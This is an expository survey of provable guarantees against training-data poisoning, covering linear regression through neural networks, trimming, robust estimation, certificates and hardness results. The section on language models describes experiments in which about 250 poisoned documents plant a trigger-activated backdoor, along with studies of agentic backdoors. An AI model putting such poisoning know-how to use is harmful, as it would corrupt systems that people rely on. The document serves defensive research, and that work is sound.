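# Provable robustness of neural-network training against data poisoning: the earlier guarantees and why finite networks were hard

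## What a guarantee against poisoned training data promises

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine-learning model's training data. Someone who can change, add or remove training examples may be able to make the finished model less accurate, make it wrong about one chosen input, or plant a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Much of the research is empirical, with some researchers building attacks and others building defences against known attacks. A smaller body of research is about proving robustness. A proof covers every attack within a stated limit, including attacks nobody has thought of yet, but it depends on assumptions about the model, the data and the attacker.

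For a long time, those assumptions mostly excluded neural networks. Karmakar, Mukherjee and Papamarkou (2023) reported in *Depth-2 neural networks under a data-poisoning attack* that, to the best of their knowledge, earlier guarantees for regression (predicting a number rather than a category) covered only linear functions.

### Training by small steps

A training set is a list of examples, each of which pairs an input x, such as the pixel values of an image, with a label y. A model is a formula with adjustable numbers, its weights w, that turns x into a prediction. The loss measures how wrong the prediction is; in regression it is usually the squared error, (prediction − y)². The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each weight, and it points in the direction in which the loss climbs fastest. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard family of training methods, draws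 one example or a small batch at random, computes the gradient there, and moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

new w = old w − η × gradient, where η is the step size.

In a simple case, a model predicts w·x with a single weight w = 1 and trains on the example x = 2, y = 3. The prediction is 2, the squared loss is 1 and the gradient is 2(wx − y)x = −4. A step with learning rate η = 0.1 moves w to 1.4, which improves the prediction to 2.8. If an adversary changes the label to 1, the gradient becomes +4 and the step moves w to 0.6. If the adversary changes the label to 1,000, the step moves w to about 400. Each later step starts from the weight this one produced, so one bad example can disturb the rest of training.

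Neural networks use the same step on a more complicated formula. A ReLU unit computes max(0, w·x): it takes a weighted sum of the inputs and outputs zero when that sum is negative. A two-layer network sends x to m such units and adds up their outputs with a second set of weights:

f(x) = a₁·max(0, w₁·x) + … + a_m·max(0, w_m·x).

The width of the network is m. Every real network has a finite width, but a good deal of theory lets m grow towards infinity because the mathematics is simpler in that limit.

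Guarantees are hard to prove for neural networks because their loss is generally not convex. A loss is convex if the midpoint between any two settings of the weights never has a higher loss than the average of their two losses. Wherever the gradient of a convex loss is zero, the loss is as low as it can go. The squared loss of a linear model is convex, but two ReLU units are enough to break convexity. Suppose the labels are y = |x| and the network is max(0, w₁x) + max(0, w₂x). The weights (1, −1) fit perfectly, and so do (−1, 1), since swapping the two units doesn't change the output. Their midpoint is (0, 0), which makes the network output zero everywhere and gives a positive loss. On a non-convex loss, where SGD ends up can depend on where it started and which examples it processed along the way, including poisoned ones.

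### What the adversary may do

No learner can withstand an adversary without limits, so every guarantee assumes some. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, classifies attacks by the stage of a system's life at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. A proof about training has to specify what the adversary may change, how much of it, what the adversary knows, and whether it acts before or during training.

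The attacker may be allowed to change only labels, only inputs, or whole examples. Blum, Hanneke and colleagues (2021), in *Robust learning under clean-label attack*, study a more limited attacker, who can only add correctly labelled examples and tries to cause mistakes on particular test inputs.

Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) describe the size of an attack with three numbers in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*. The adversary may alter at most n examples, moving each input by at most ε and each label by at most ν. Setting ε = 0 limits the attack to label-flipping, and setting ν = 0 limits it to changing inputs. The paper also covers an adversary who replaces up to n examples with arbitrary points within the permitted range of inputs.

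These numbers describe very different attacks. Suppose the training set holds 60,000 images with labels 0 or 1 and pixel values between 0 and 1. One adversary relabels 1% of the images, 600 of them, from 0 to 1. Another leaves the labels alone and brightens the same pixel by 0.01 in every image. Each attack adds 600 units in total and raises an average by 0.01, the average label in the first case and the average brightness of that pixel in the second. After the relabelling, 59,400 examples are still correct, and a learner could undo the attack if it could find the other 600. After the brightening, every example is slightly wrong, so discarding some of them doesn't help, although no single example can do much damage. Small shifts also add up if the adversary can change every pixel. In a 784-pixel image, moving each pixel by 0.01 can change the output of a linear model with weights of size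 0.1 by up to 0.78. A proof of robustness to relabelling 1% of the examples therefore doesn't necessarily cover shifts of 0.01 in all of them.

Theorists tend to assume that the attacker knows a lot, since a guarantee against a well-informed attacker also holds against a less informed one. The attacker in Sosnin and colleagues' work knows the data, the architecture and the weights at every step of training. In *Guarantees on Learning Depth-2 Neural Networks Under a Data Poisoning Attack* (Karmakar, Mukherjee and Muthukumar, 2020), the attacker can base each distortion on all the data seen so far and on the true network that generates the labels.

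The form of the attacker's budget also depends on when the attacker acts. In the older "causative" model, the attacker adds poisoned examples equal to some fraction of the defender's clean sample before training starts. The attacker in Karmakar and colleagues' model works online, so it doesn't need the whole dataset at the start. Each time the learner draws an example, the attacker has a probability β(x), which may depend on the input, of being able to add any amount up to a bound θ to the label. When β = 1 it can distort every label, which a budget that assumes most of the data is clean cannot describe.

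### Theorems about learners, certificates for one run

Two kinds of statement are called guarantees. The first is a learner theorem, in which a mathematician proves, before seeing any data, that a training method will do well on all data from some class of distributions and under all attacks within the budget.

The strongest common guarantee is parameter recovery. It assumes that some network with weights w* produced the clean labels exactly (such labels are called realizable), and it bounds the distance between the trained weights and w* by some r, with probability at least 1 − δ. For a single ReLU unit, the trained prediction then differs from the true one by at most r‖x‖ on every input x, including inputs not in the training data. How small r can be depends on the attack. Karmakar and colleagues note that some attacks make arbitrarily accurate recovery impossible in principle. If the budget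 lets the adversary relabel the data exactly as some other network would have, no learner can tell which network is the true one.

A bound on excess risk is a weaker guarantee and does not require true weights to exist. It compares the trained model's expected loss on clean data with the best loss achievable in the same model class. If the best network of a given width has a loss of 0.10 and training under attack ends at 0.12, the excess risk is 0.02. *Robust Learning for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang, Mianjy and Arora, 2021) studies SGD on two-layer ReLU networks and presents, among other results, an excess-risk bound under clean-label attacks, averaged over the random starting weights and training sample. Such a bound does not identify which inputs account for the loss. Blum and colleagues address this with what they call the attackable rate, the probability of drawing a test input that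 the adversary could have made the learner get wrong.

The second kind of statement is a certificate, computed for one dataset and one training run. Sosnin and colleagues write the whole process as a single optimization problem, whose solution is the dataset that does the most harm after training, out of all those the adversary could have produced. If even that dataset leaves a given prediction unchanged, the prediction is certified. The certificate doesn't assume that the data come from a distribution or that true weights exist, but it holds only for the dataset, random seed and order of examples it was computed for.

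Certificates also differ in what a failure to certify means. A method is sound if everything it certifies is really safe, and complete if it certifies everything that is safe. Earlier methods for ordinary network training were sound but incomplete, so a refusal could mean either a real weakness or a loose calculation. The 2026 method is both sound and complete, though so far its exact certificates come from small linear models. (Another route changes the training method itself: train many models on separate parts of the data and let them vote, so that one bad example can spoil only one vote.)

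Both kinds of statement are easy to confuse with the more familiar guarantees about inputs changed at test time. Those guarantees take the trained model as fixed and concern its expected loss when an adversary can replace each test input with the worst point nearby. In poisoning, the adversary changes the training data, so the weights may be wrong even if the test input is unaltered. Neither guarantee implies the other. A network may come through poisoned training with nearly the right weights and still change its answer when someone alters a few pixels. One that passes every test-time check may still have learned wrong outputs from poisoned data.

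### A share of the data or a number of examples

An adversary's budget can be stated as a fraction of the training set or as a number of examples. The two are equivalent for a fixed training set, since 1% of 60,000 examples is 600. If the dataset grows to 60 million examples, however, a 1% budget lets the adversary control 600,000 of them, while a budget of 600 covers only 0.001%. Theorems about robust learning often use fractions, and certificates often use counts. For language models, there is now some evidence about which describes real attackers better.

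*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment, run by researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained language models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens (word fragments) of text per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text and ran each of the 24 configurations with three random seeds, for 72 models in all. The poisoned documents were meant to plant a simple backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035%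 of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. If the attack had required the same share of the training data at every size, the largest model would have needed roughly 5,400 poisoned documents.

The experiment tried only three counts, so "near-constant" means only that the threshold lay somewhere between 100 and 250 documents at every size, while the amount of clean text at the standard setting grew more than twentyfold. That is still hard to reconcile with a constant share. In its account of the work, Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. Fine-tuning experiments also suggest that count matters more than share. Souly and colleagues found that a hundredfold increase in clean data barely changed the attack's success, and *SilentCall* (2026), with 161 fine-tuning runs on one 4-billion-parameter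 model, found that the number of poisoned examples mattered and their share did not. The 2025 experiments did not settle whether such backdoors survive the later stages of training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that some do, in models of up to 4 billion parameters, but they state their poisoning budget as a rate and used the same amount of text for every model, so their result doesn't help decide between share and count.

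*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) makes a first attempt at explaining the near-constant finding. It exactly solves a small model, a single quadratic unit that fits data from two bell-shaped clusters. The attacker's budget has two parts, the poisoned fraction π and the strength α of the trigger added to each poisoned input. If the unit's features stay frozen during training, the trigger strength must scale as π^(−1/2), so an attacker who poisons a hundredth as much of the data needs a trigger ten times as strong. If the features adapt to the data, the exponent becomes −1/4 and a trigger about 3.2 times as strong is enough. This only partly explains the finding. For a fixed number of poisoned examples in a dataset twenty times larger, the formula still requires a trigger about twice as strong, whereas Souly and colleagues never strengthened theirs.

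A theorem that tolerated a poisoned fraction of 1%, or even 0.01%, for these models would cover this attack too, because 250 documents fit comfortably inside either budget. But a bound on excess risk would not rule out a backdoor. Excess risk is an average over clean data, which almost never contain the trigger, so a model with a working backdoor can have an excess risk close to zero. In Seddik and Seddik's model, the attack leaves accuracy on clean inputs unchanged to first order in π. Parameter recovery would rule out most such backdoors, because it constrains the model on every input, and a certificate could rule one out for a particular triggered input.

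### Three conditions at once

By 2020 there were theorems about poisoned linear regression and about networks of unlimited width. Karmakar and colleagues said it remained an open challenge to give even one example of provably robust training that met three conditions at once.

- The network is finite. (The 2020 version has "realistically large/finite"; the 2023 version has just "finite".)
- The training algorithm is iterative and stochastic, as SGD is.
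- An adversary corrupts the training data.

Whether the gap was really this empty in 2023 depends on how one reads the first condition. The 2021 theorem by Wang and colleagues covers networks of finite width, but it assumes that the data are separable in a sense that comes from the infinitely wide network, and it requires the width to exceed a lower bound and stay below an upper bound that depends on the data. Karmakar and colleagues therefore count it among the results on asymptotically large networks, which seems a fair description of what the proof relies on, although the networks are literally finite. The 2021 theorem also concerns classification, whereas Karmakar and colleagues' own theorem concerns regression with two-layer networks whose units all share one filter of weights. The second condition is also looser than it may look, because it requires only an algorithm with the general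 structure of SGD, and the one in their theorem doesn't follow the gradient.

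## Linear regression and the first limits, 1985 to 2019

The oldest theorems about corrupted training data concern classification, and the best known of them sets a limit that applies to every learner. In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant defined a model now known as probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. A learner succeeds in this model if, with high probability, it finds a rule whose error is below a chosen target ε, whatever distribution the examples come from. The original model assumes clean data, but Valiant's *Learning Disjunction of Conjunctions* (1985) allowed for errors. Each time the learner asks for an example, an adversary supplies it with fixed probability ρ. The adversary has unlimited computing power and knows the true rule, the distribution of the data and the internal state of the learner. The attacker in Karmakar and colleagues' model is much weaker, because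 it can only shift labels by a bounded amount.

Valiant suspected that learning was feasible only if such errors were very rare. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993), worked out how rare they have to be.

### Two rules that produce the same data

Suppose that either of two classification rules, c₁ and c₂, could be the true one. Both rules label input P positive and input N negative. Input A is positive only under c₁, and input B is positive only under c₂. The learner can ask for a positive example or a negative one.

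If c₁ is true, let the clean positive examples be A with probability ε and P otherwise. Whenever the adversary gets its turn, it returns B. If c₂ is true, let the clean positives be B with probability ε and P otherwise, and let the adversary return A. A learner that asks for positive examples then sees these frequencies:

| True rule | A | P | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| c₁ | (1 − ρ)ε | (1 − ρ)(1 − ε) | ρ |
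| c₂ | ρ | (1 − ρ)(1 − ε) | (1 − ρ)ε |

The two rows are identical when ρ = (1 − ρ)ε, which gives

ρ = ε/(1 + ε).

For a target error of ε = 0.1, the limit is 0.1/1.1 = 1/11, or about 9.1%. Out of 1,100 positive examples, the learner sees on average 900 copies of P, 100 of A and 100 of B, whether c₁ or c₂ is true. The same construction with A and B exchanged makes the negative examples identical too. To get its error below 0.1, the learner must call A positive and B negative if c₁ is true, and the reverse if c₂ is true, but it can't determine from the data which rule is true. More data or computing power doesn't help, because the frequencies are the same under both rules. An adversary with a higher error rate can return honest examples part of the time to bring the rate down to exactly 1/11.

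Learning still takes a lot of data when the error rate is just under the limit of ε/(1 + ε). *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* gives the number of examples required as on the order of ε/Δ² + d/Δ, where Δ is the gap between the error rate and the limit, and d measures the richness of the class of rules. At ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, the first term is 1,000 for Δ = 0.01 and 100,000 for Δ = 0.001.

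In the other direction, Kearns and Li showed that a learner can reach the target if ρ is below ε/4, which is 2.5% in this example, given a large enough sample and a rule that disagrees with close to the fewest possible examples. Finding that rule may take an exhaustive search. For some classes an efficient algorithm can handle the highest error rate that any learner can tolerate, but for others efficient algorithms seem to tolerate less. For example, an efficient learner that outputs conjunctions of conditions ("x₁ and not x₃ and x₇") and approaches the highest tolerable rate would also yield a better approximation algorithm for set cover, a standard hard problem of covering a collection of elements with as few of the given sets as possible. A learner of conjunctions over n variables that uses only positive examples can tolerate only an error rate below ε/(n − 1), which is 0.1% for 101 variables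 and ε = 0.1.

Random errors are much less harmful than malicious ones. If each label flips independently with the same probability, efficient algorithms can learn some of the same classes at any flip rate below one half. Valiant's model has stayed in use for forty years because of this difference, and *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) still starts from that model.

The bound of ε/(1 + ε) depends on requiring the learner to handle every distribution. The proof uses a distribution on which the two rules disagree on only a tenth of the positive examples and a tenth of the negative ones, so the adversary needs to forge few examples. Regression theorists assumed more about the data, which let them prove much stronger guarantees.

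### One bad label among five

Least squares, the standard method of linear regression, picks the weights that minimize the sum of squared errors. With a single weight w and predictions wx, the solution is w = Σxy/Σx². For five examples with inputs x of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and labels y of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, Σxy = 110 and Σx² = 55, so w = 2 and the fit is perfect.

Now an adversary changes the last label from 10 to −12. The sum Σxy becomes 60 − 60 = 0, and the fitted weight is 0. Four of the five examples still lie on the line y = 2x, but the model predicts zero everywhere. Changing the last label by an amount b moves the weight by 5b/55 = b/11, so an adversary free to choose b can give the weight any value.

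One remedy is to drop the example with the largest residual (label minus prediction) in absolute value and refit. After the bad fit, the residuals are 2, 4, 6, 8 and −12, and the −12 belongs to the corrupted example. Refitting on the other four gives a weight of 60/30 = 2 again. Adrien-Marie Legendre recommended rejecting equations with inadmissibly large errors in 1805, in the work that introduced least squares. But according to Bhatia, Jain and Kar (2015), in *Robust Regression via Hard Thresholding*, nobody before them had rigorously analysed the technique for finite samples.

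### Fit, drop, refit

Bhatia and colleagues' algorithm, TORRENT, assumes that labels are y = w*·x + b, where b is zero for all but a share α of the n examples. The adversary sees all the inputs, the true weights w* and the clean labels before deciding which labels to change and by how much. The learner picks a share τ of at least α to discard, then proceeds as follows.

1. Fit least squares to all n examples.
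2. Compute the residual of every example and keep the (1 − τ)n examples with the smallest residuals in absolute value.
3. Refit least squares on the examples kept.
4. Recompute the residuals of all n examples, including those dropped earlier, and go back to step 2. Stop when the residuals on the kept examples are close to zero.

A clean example dropped by mistake can therefore return in a later round. Whether the procedure finds w* depends on how evenly the inputs are spread. With a single weight, let Λ be the largest value of Σx² over any τn examples, and let λ be the smallest value of Σx² over any (1 − τ)n examples. With many weights, Λ and λ are the corresponding eigenvalues, which means that they measure the sums of squares along the worst direction. TORRENT recovers w* to any desired accuracy if

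(1 + √2) Λ/λ < 1.

The condition prevents any small group of examples from having too much influence relative to the rest. It must hold for every such group because the adversary can see the inputs and will corrupt the group with the most relative influence.

The proof is short. Write S for the examples kept in some round. The refitted weight is

w_new = w* + Σxb/Σx², with both sums over S,

so it equals the true weight plus a term that depends only on the corruptions still in the kept set. (In the five-point example this term was b/11.) The next round of dropping keeps the examples with the smallest residuals, so their total squared residual cannot exceed that of an equally large set of clean examples. Let B be the combined size of the corruptions in the kept set, B′ the same quantity one round later, and r = Λ/λ. Putting the two facts together gives

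B′² ≤ r²B² + 2rBB′,

and solving this quadratic inequality for B′ gives B′ ≤ (1 + √2)rB. If the factor in front of B is below 1, the surviving corruptions shrink in every round and the weights converge on w*.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the five-point example with one point dropped, Λ is 25 and λ is 30, so the left-hand side is about 2.0 and the theorem doesn't apply, although the method worked. If all five inputs had the same size, the left-hand side would be about 0.6 and the theorem would apply.

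Bhatia and colleagues prove that, for Gaussian inputs, the condition holds with high probability when τ is below 1/65 and the number of examples is at least on the order of the number of weights. That allows up to 923 bad labels in 60,000. The corruptions then shrink by at least a tenth per round, so 66 rounds reduce them by a factor of a thousand. The method probably tolerates more bad labels than the proof guarantees. In experiments with 50,000 weights and 40% of the labels corrupted, a variant of TORRENT still had lower error than the then-standard convex methods and ran about twenty times faster.

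No method can tolerate corruption of half the labels. An adversary who controls half the labels can pick false weights w̃ and label its examples w̃·x. Half the data then fit w* perfectly and half fit w̃, with nothing to distinguish the genuine half. Kearns and Li used the same argument, but the limit here is far higher because two linear functions with different weights give different outputs on almost every Gaussian input. An adversary must therefore forge half the labels to make the two functions indistinguishable.

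The learner must choose τ without knowing α, which is a practical weakness. Four years later, *Adaptive Hard Thresholding for Near-optimal Consistent Robust Regression* (2019) still left a completely parameter-free algorithm to future research.

### Where linearity enters

Three steps of this argument fail for a neural network. The formula for w_new comes from solving the least-squares problem exactly, and it separates the true weights cleanly from the effect of the corruptions. A network has no such formula, and hardness results for training networks mean that even the refitting step may have no efficient solution. TORRENT also has a variant that replaces the refit with one gradient step on the kept examples, but its proof still relies on the squared loss of a linear model. (That variant is iterative without being stochastic, since it uses all the kept examples at every step.)

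Λ and λ depend only on the inputs, so they are fixed before training starts. For a network, the natural counterpart of the input x is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, which changes whenever the weights do. If a ReLU unit outputs zero on an example, the gradient for that unit's weights is also zero, so the example contributes nothing to λ for those weights.

The limit of one half no longer holds either. Consider two networks that are identical except that one has an extra unit with a threshold, max(0, w·x − c), which is active on only 1% of inputs, so the networks agree on the other 99%. An adversary who relabels half of the inputs where they differ, 0.5% of the dataset, can make the data look the same whichever network is the true one. Exact recovery against an adversary who corrupts a constant share of labels is therefore impossible for such networks unless some assumption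 rules out rarely active units. An excess-risk bound, by contrast, could still hold if the learner got the extra unit wrong, provided that unit's output is small.

### When the adversary can also change inputs

TORRENT's guarantee covers only corrupted labels. The earlier four clean examples, with inputs 1 to 4 and labels 2, 4, 6 and 8, show why corrupted inputs are worse. If the adversary adds a fifth example with input 20 and label 0, least squares gives w = 60/430, or about 0.14. The bad example's residual is only −2.8, because its large input has pulled the line almost onto it. The clean example with input 4 has the largest residual, 7.4, so the procedure drops it, refits, and gets w ≈ 0.07. That example still has the largest residual, so the procedure drops it again and w stays the same. Dropping the bad example instead would have given a perfect fit.

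Replacing squared errors with absolute errors doesn't solve the problem. The bad label of −12 then does no harm, because lowering the weight from 2 by a small amount d adds 10d to the total error on the four clean examples and removes only 5d from the error on the bad one. The weight therefore stays at 2. But for the bad example with input 20, the same change adds 10d and removes 20d, so the weight falls to 0.

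Chen, Caramanis and Mannor (2013), in *Robust High Dimensional Sparse Regression and Matching Pursuit*, proved that this failure affects practically every convex method. They study sparse regression, in which there are more weights than examples but only k of the p weights are nonzero, and the goal is to find out which. Their adversary picks false weights with the same nonzero values as the true ones, but attached to the wrong features. It then adds a single example whose inputs are zero on all the true features and enormous on the false ones, with the label that the false weights predict. Any model that uses only the true features predicts 0 for this example and incurs an enormous loss. The false weights fit it exactly and incur an ordinary, fixed loss on the other examples, so the method selects them. The result covers any convex loss that grows without limit and any penalty that treats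 all features alike. When only labels are corrupted, however, one of these methods recovers the weights exactly even if a constant share of the examples are outliers.

Chen and colleagues obtained a positive result by a different method. If the inputs are independent with variance one, the average of x_j·y over clean data equals the weight on feature j. Even one corrupted example can shift an ordinary average by any amount, so the learner first discards the products that are largest in absolute value. A bounded number of arbitrarily bad examples cannot change this "trimmed inner product" by much, which is why *Robust Elastic Net Regression* (Liu, 2015) later built on it. Chen and colleagues use it to identify the correct features despite up to the order of n/(√k · log p) corrupted examples, where n is the number of clean ones. Searching through every possible subset of examples and features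 can fail with the order of n/k corrupted examples, so their method tolerates more corruption whenever √k is larger than log p.

Their guarantee also covers an adversary who corrupts a limited number of entries in each column of the data instead of whole examples. In a genetics study, for instance, each gene's expression level might be misread in a few experiments, and the affected experiments might differ from gene to gene. Every example can then contain an error, so there may be no clean subset to find. Karmakar and colleagues describe earlier work as limited to small corrupted subsets or structured corruption. That description fits this result only loosely, although the number of errors per column must still be small.

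Trimming removes extreme products, but an adversary can keep its products within the normal range and still shift each estimated weight by an amount proportional to the corrupted share α. Bhatia and colleagues put the resulting error at about α√p when the p weights are not sparse. With 10,000 weights, the bound is therefore informative only if α is below about 1%, and it does not guarantee exact recovery even with unlimited data.

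### What TRIM proves

The best-known trimming defence in the security literature is TRIM, which Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues introduced in *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018). Their attacker adds αn poisoned examples to n clean ones and may choose both inputs and labels. TRIM searches for the n of these (1 + α)n examples that a linear model can fit with the smallest loss. Like TORRENT, it alternates between fitting the model and selecting the n examples with the smallest residuals.

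Suppose TRIM finds the true minimum of this objective. Its total loss on the n examples it chooses is at most the best clean model's total loss on the n clean examples, since TRIM could have chosen that model and those examples. At most αn of the chosen examples are poisoned, so at least (1 − α)n are clean. The average loss on these clean examples is therefore at most 1/(1 − α) times the best clean model's average loss. With α = 0.2, the learned model fits at least 80% of the clean training data with an average loss at most 1.25 times that of clean training.

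The guarantee doesn't bound the error on the other 20% of the clean data or the distance between the learned weights and the true ones. More importantly, it applies to the true minimum, whereas Jagielski and colleagues prove only that their alternating procedure stops. It must stop because the loss can't increase from one round to the next and there are finitely many subsets to choose from, but as the example with input 20 showed, it can stop without reaching that minimum. TRIM performed well against the attacks its designers tried, but the theorem is about an idealized version that always finds the minimum.

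### Guarantees that assume structure

Other results barely limit how many examples the adversary can corrupt, but assume that the corruption or the data has a known form. *Exact Recoverability from Dense Corrupted Observations via l1 Minimization* (Nguyen and Tran, 2011) treats the label corruptions b as unknowns alongside the weights w. Among all pairs w and b that fit the data exactly, with Xw + b = y, the learner chooses the one that minimizes Σ|w_j| + λΣ|b_i|, where λ sets the balance between the two sums. Under the right conditions, this recovers the true weights w* even if almost all the labels are wrong.

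This doesn't contradict the limit of one half, because the adversary is weaker. As Bhatia and colleagues point out, the result assumes the adversary chooses its corruptions without regard to the inputs or the true weights. Such an adversary can make labels wildly wrong but can't make them consistent with one particular false model. The inputs must also come from a restricted family, here rows drawn from a suitable orthogonal matrix. The problem is convex because the constraint Xw + b = y is linear in the unknowns w and b. Replacing Xw with a network would make the constraint nonlinear and the problem nonconvex.

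Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, in *Robust Regression and Lasso* (2008), consider an adversary who may disturb every input but only slightly. For each feature, the adversary can add any vector Δ_j to the column of values that the feature takes across the dataset, as long as the length of Δ_j is at most λ. The learner wants the weights whose error is smallest under the worst such disturbance. Disturbing the inputs changes the vector of residuals from y − Xw to

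(y − Xw) − (w₁Δ₁ + … + w_pΔ_p).

Its length is therefore at most ‖y − Xw‖ + λΣ|w_j|, and the adversary can reach this maximum by lining up every Δ_j with the residuals. Minimizing the worst case then means minimizing the ordinary error plus λ times the sum of the absolute weights. This is the lasso, a standard method that statisticians had been using for an unrelated purpose, setting many weights to zero.

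In the earlier example, where an adversary brightens one pixel by 0.01 in all 60,000 images, the disturbance has length 0.01 × √60,000, or about 2.4, so a penalty with λ = 2.5 covers it. But the guarantee only bounds error on the disturbed training data. It doesn't imply that the weights are close to those that clean data would have produced, and Chen and colleagues stress that their notion of robustness is completely different. *The Trimmed Lasso* (2017) similarly contrasts the lasso, which protects against the worst disturbance of every column, with trimming, which lets the learner discard what seems to be corrupted. The derivation also needs a linear model, because in a deep network a disturbance of the inputs passes through several layers and its worst effect isn't a simple sum over the weights.

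Liu, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Linear Regression Against Training Data Poisoning*, assume structure in the clean data rather than in the attack. Real features are often redundant, so a few underlying factors account for most of their variation and the input matrix is close to low rank. Their method estimates this low-dimensional space in a way that resists bad examples, then runs a trimmed regression inside it. The assumption helps because poisoned inputs that don't lie near the space stand out, and those that do can distort the regression in far fewer directions. The guarantee doesn't apply if the clean features aren't close to low rank.

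### A constant share of corrupted examples in polynomial time

By 2017, TORRENT could handle a constant share of corrupted examples only if the inputs were clean. Chen and colleagues allowed corrupted inputs, but the corrupted share had to shrink as the problem grew. *Efficient Algorithms for Outlier-Robust Regression* (Klivans, Kothari and Meka, 2018) removed both restrictions with a polynomial-time algorithm for an adversary who may replace a constant share α of the examples, including both inputs and labels.

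Klivans and colleagues start from the same objective as TRIM, a large subset of the data and a linear function that fits it well. TRIM alternates between the two, which can get stuck. They instead relax the problem into a larger convex one using the sum-of-squares method, a systematic way of replacing polynomial constraints with convex constraints on many more variables. The clean inputs must satisfy a condition called certifiable hypercontractivity, which roughly requires that no linear function of the inputs gets most of its variance from a few rare examples. Gaussian inputs satisfy it. Under this condition, clean data can't contain an outlier as influential as the input of 20 in the five-point example, so an adversary can't hide one there. The basic version bounds the excess risk, meaning the excess squared error on clean data, by a quantity of the order of √α times the size of the label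 noise, measured through its fourth moment. They also prove that some assumption on the distribution is unavoidable.

Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart obtained sharper bounds for Gaussian inputs in *Efficient Algorithms and Lower Bounds for Robust Linear Regression* (2019). The labels follow a true linear model plus random noise with standard deviation σ, and the adversary again corrupts a share α of whole examples. When the inputs are uncorrelated and have variance one, an efficient algorithm finds weights within a distance of order σα·log(1/α) from the true ones. For α = 0.01 this is about 0.046σ, ignoring constants. No algorithm can do better than order σα, here 0.01σ, even with unlimited data. Unlike Chen and colleagues' α√p bound, the efficient algorithm's bound doesn't grow with the number of weights.

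If the correlations between the inputs are unknown, achieving the same accuracy requires more data. The efficient algorithm needs additional unlabelled examples of the order of p²/α², whereas an algorithm with unlimited computing time would need only about p/α² examples in total. For 100 weights and α = 0.01, that is about a hundred million examples compared with one million. As evidence that this gap is real, the paper shows that any efficient algorithm from a broad family (those that access the data only through estimated averages) must have an error of the order of σ√α, or 0.1σ in this example, if it uses substantially fewer than p² examples.

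These algorithms work because linear regression reduces to estimating a few averages, such as those of x_j·y and x_i·x_j, and statisticians had just learned to estimate averages robustly in high dimensions. No fixed list of averages determines a network's best weights, although methods that filter examples by their gradients extended part of the idea to other models.

### The cost of checking one dataset

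All of these polynomial-time results rely on well-behaved data. Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) showed in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* that without such an assumption, even checking how fragile a given dataset is can be intractable. Their attacker flips training labels so that a linear classifier will give one chosen test input the attacker's preferred label. They define the dataset's robustness as the smallest number of flips after which some linear classifier fits every training label and also gives the test input that label. Deciding whether this number is below a given threshold is NP-complete, so no algorithm can do it efficiently on all datasets unless P = NP.

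The proof translates vertex cover, a known hard problem, into a poisoning problem. A vertex cover of a graph is a set of points that touches every link, and the task is to find a small one. Gupta and colleagues create a training example labelled −1 for each point and one labelled +1 for each link. A link's example has the features of both its endpoints plus one extra feature. The test input has only the extra feature, and the attacker wants it labelled −1, so that feature must have a negative weight. A link's example can then stay positive only if at least one of its endpoints has a positive weight, which requires flipping that endpoint's label. For a triangle, the smallest successful attack flips two of the three points' labels, matching the size of the smallest vertex cover.

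The argument as sketched in the paper works only for classifiers without a constant term. If the classifier can add a constant to its score, weights of 9 on every feature and a constant of −10 satisfy all the requirements for the triangle with no flips. A simple fix is to add more all-zero examples with label +1 than there are points. A negative constant would then require too many flips, and the rest of the argument holds.

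NP-completeness concerns the hardest datasets, and real ones may be easier. Gupta and colleagues compute bounds instead of the exact number. For the lower bound, they split the dataset into small parts, solve each part exactly by integer programming and add up the results. This is valid because any classifier that satisfies the attacker must make at least the minimum number of errors on every part. For the upper bound, they train a classifier that gives the test input the attacker's label and count its errors. On 15 public datasets, the average robustness was as low as 3% in some cases. In a collection of thousands of handwritten digits, changing just two labels could make a linear classifier classify one of the 0s as a 4.

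## Outlier removal and robust gradients, 2016 to 2019

The regression algorithms of 2018 and 2019 rely on robust averages from two papers, *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2016) and *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance* (Lai, Rao and Vempala, 2016). The two groups found efficient methods at almost the same time. Earlier efficient methods had errors that grew with the number of dimensions.

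### Corrupted points that look normal

Suppose a dataset holds 990,000 clean points in 10,000 dimensions, and each coordinate is an independent Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. An adversary adds 10,000 copies of the point (1, 1, …, 1), which make up 1% of the total. No single copy looks suspicious, because each of its coordinates is one standard deviation from the mean and its distance from the origin is √10,000 = 100, about the same as for a clean point. But all the copies lie in the same direction from the mean, so they shift the average by 0.01 in every coordinate, which adds up to an error of length 0.01 × 100 = 1. In d dimensions, a corrupted share ε can cause such an error of about ε√d. Taking the median of each coordinate is no better, because each median shifts by about 0.0127, for a total error of 1.27.

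A learner can detect the copies by the variance they add. Projecting a point onto the direction of (1, 1, …, 1) means adding up its coordinates and dividing by 100. The clean points land around 0 with variance 1, and the copies land at 100. The variance of the whole dataset is about 100 in this direction and close to 1 in directions at right angles to it. The learner can therefore find the direction by computing the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix, without knowing anything about the attack.

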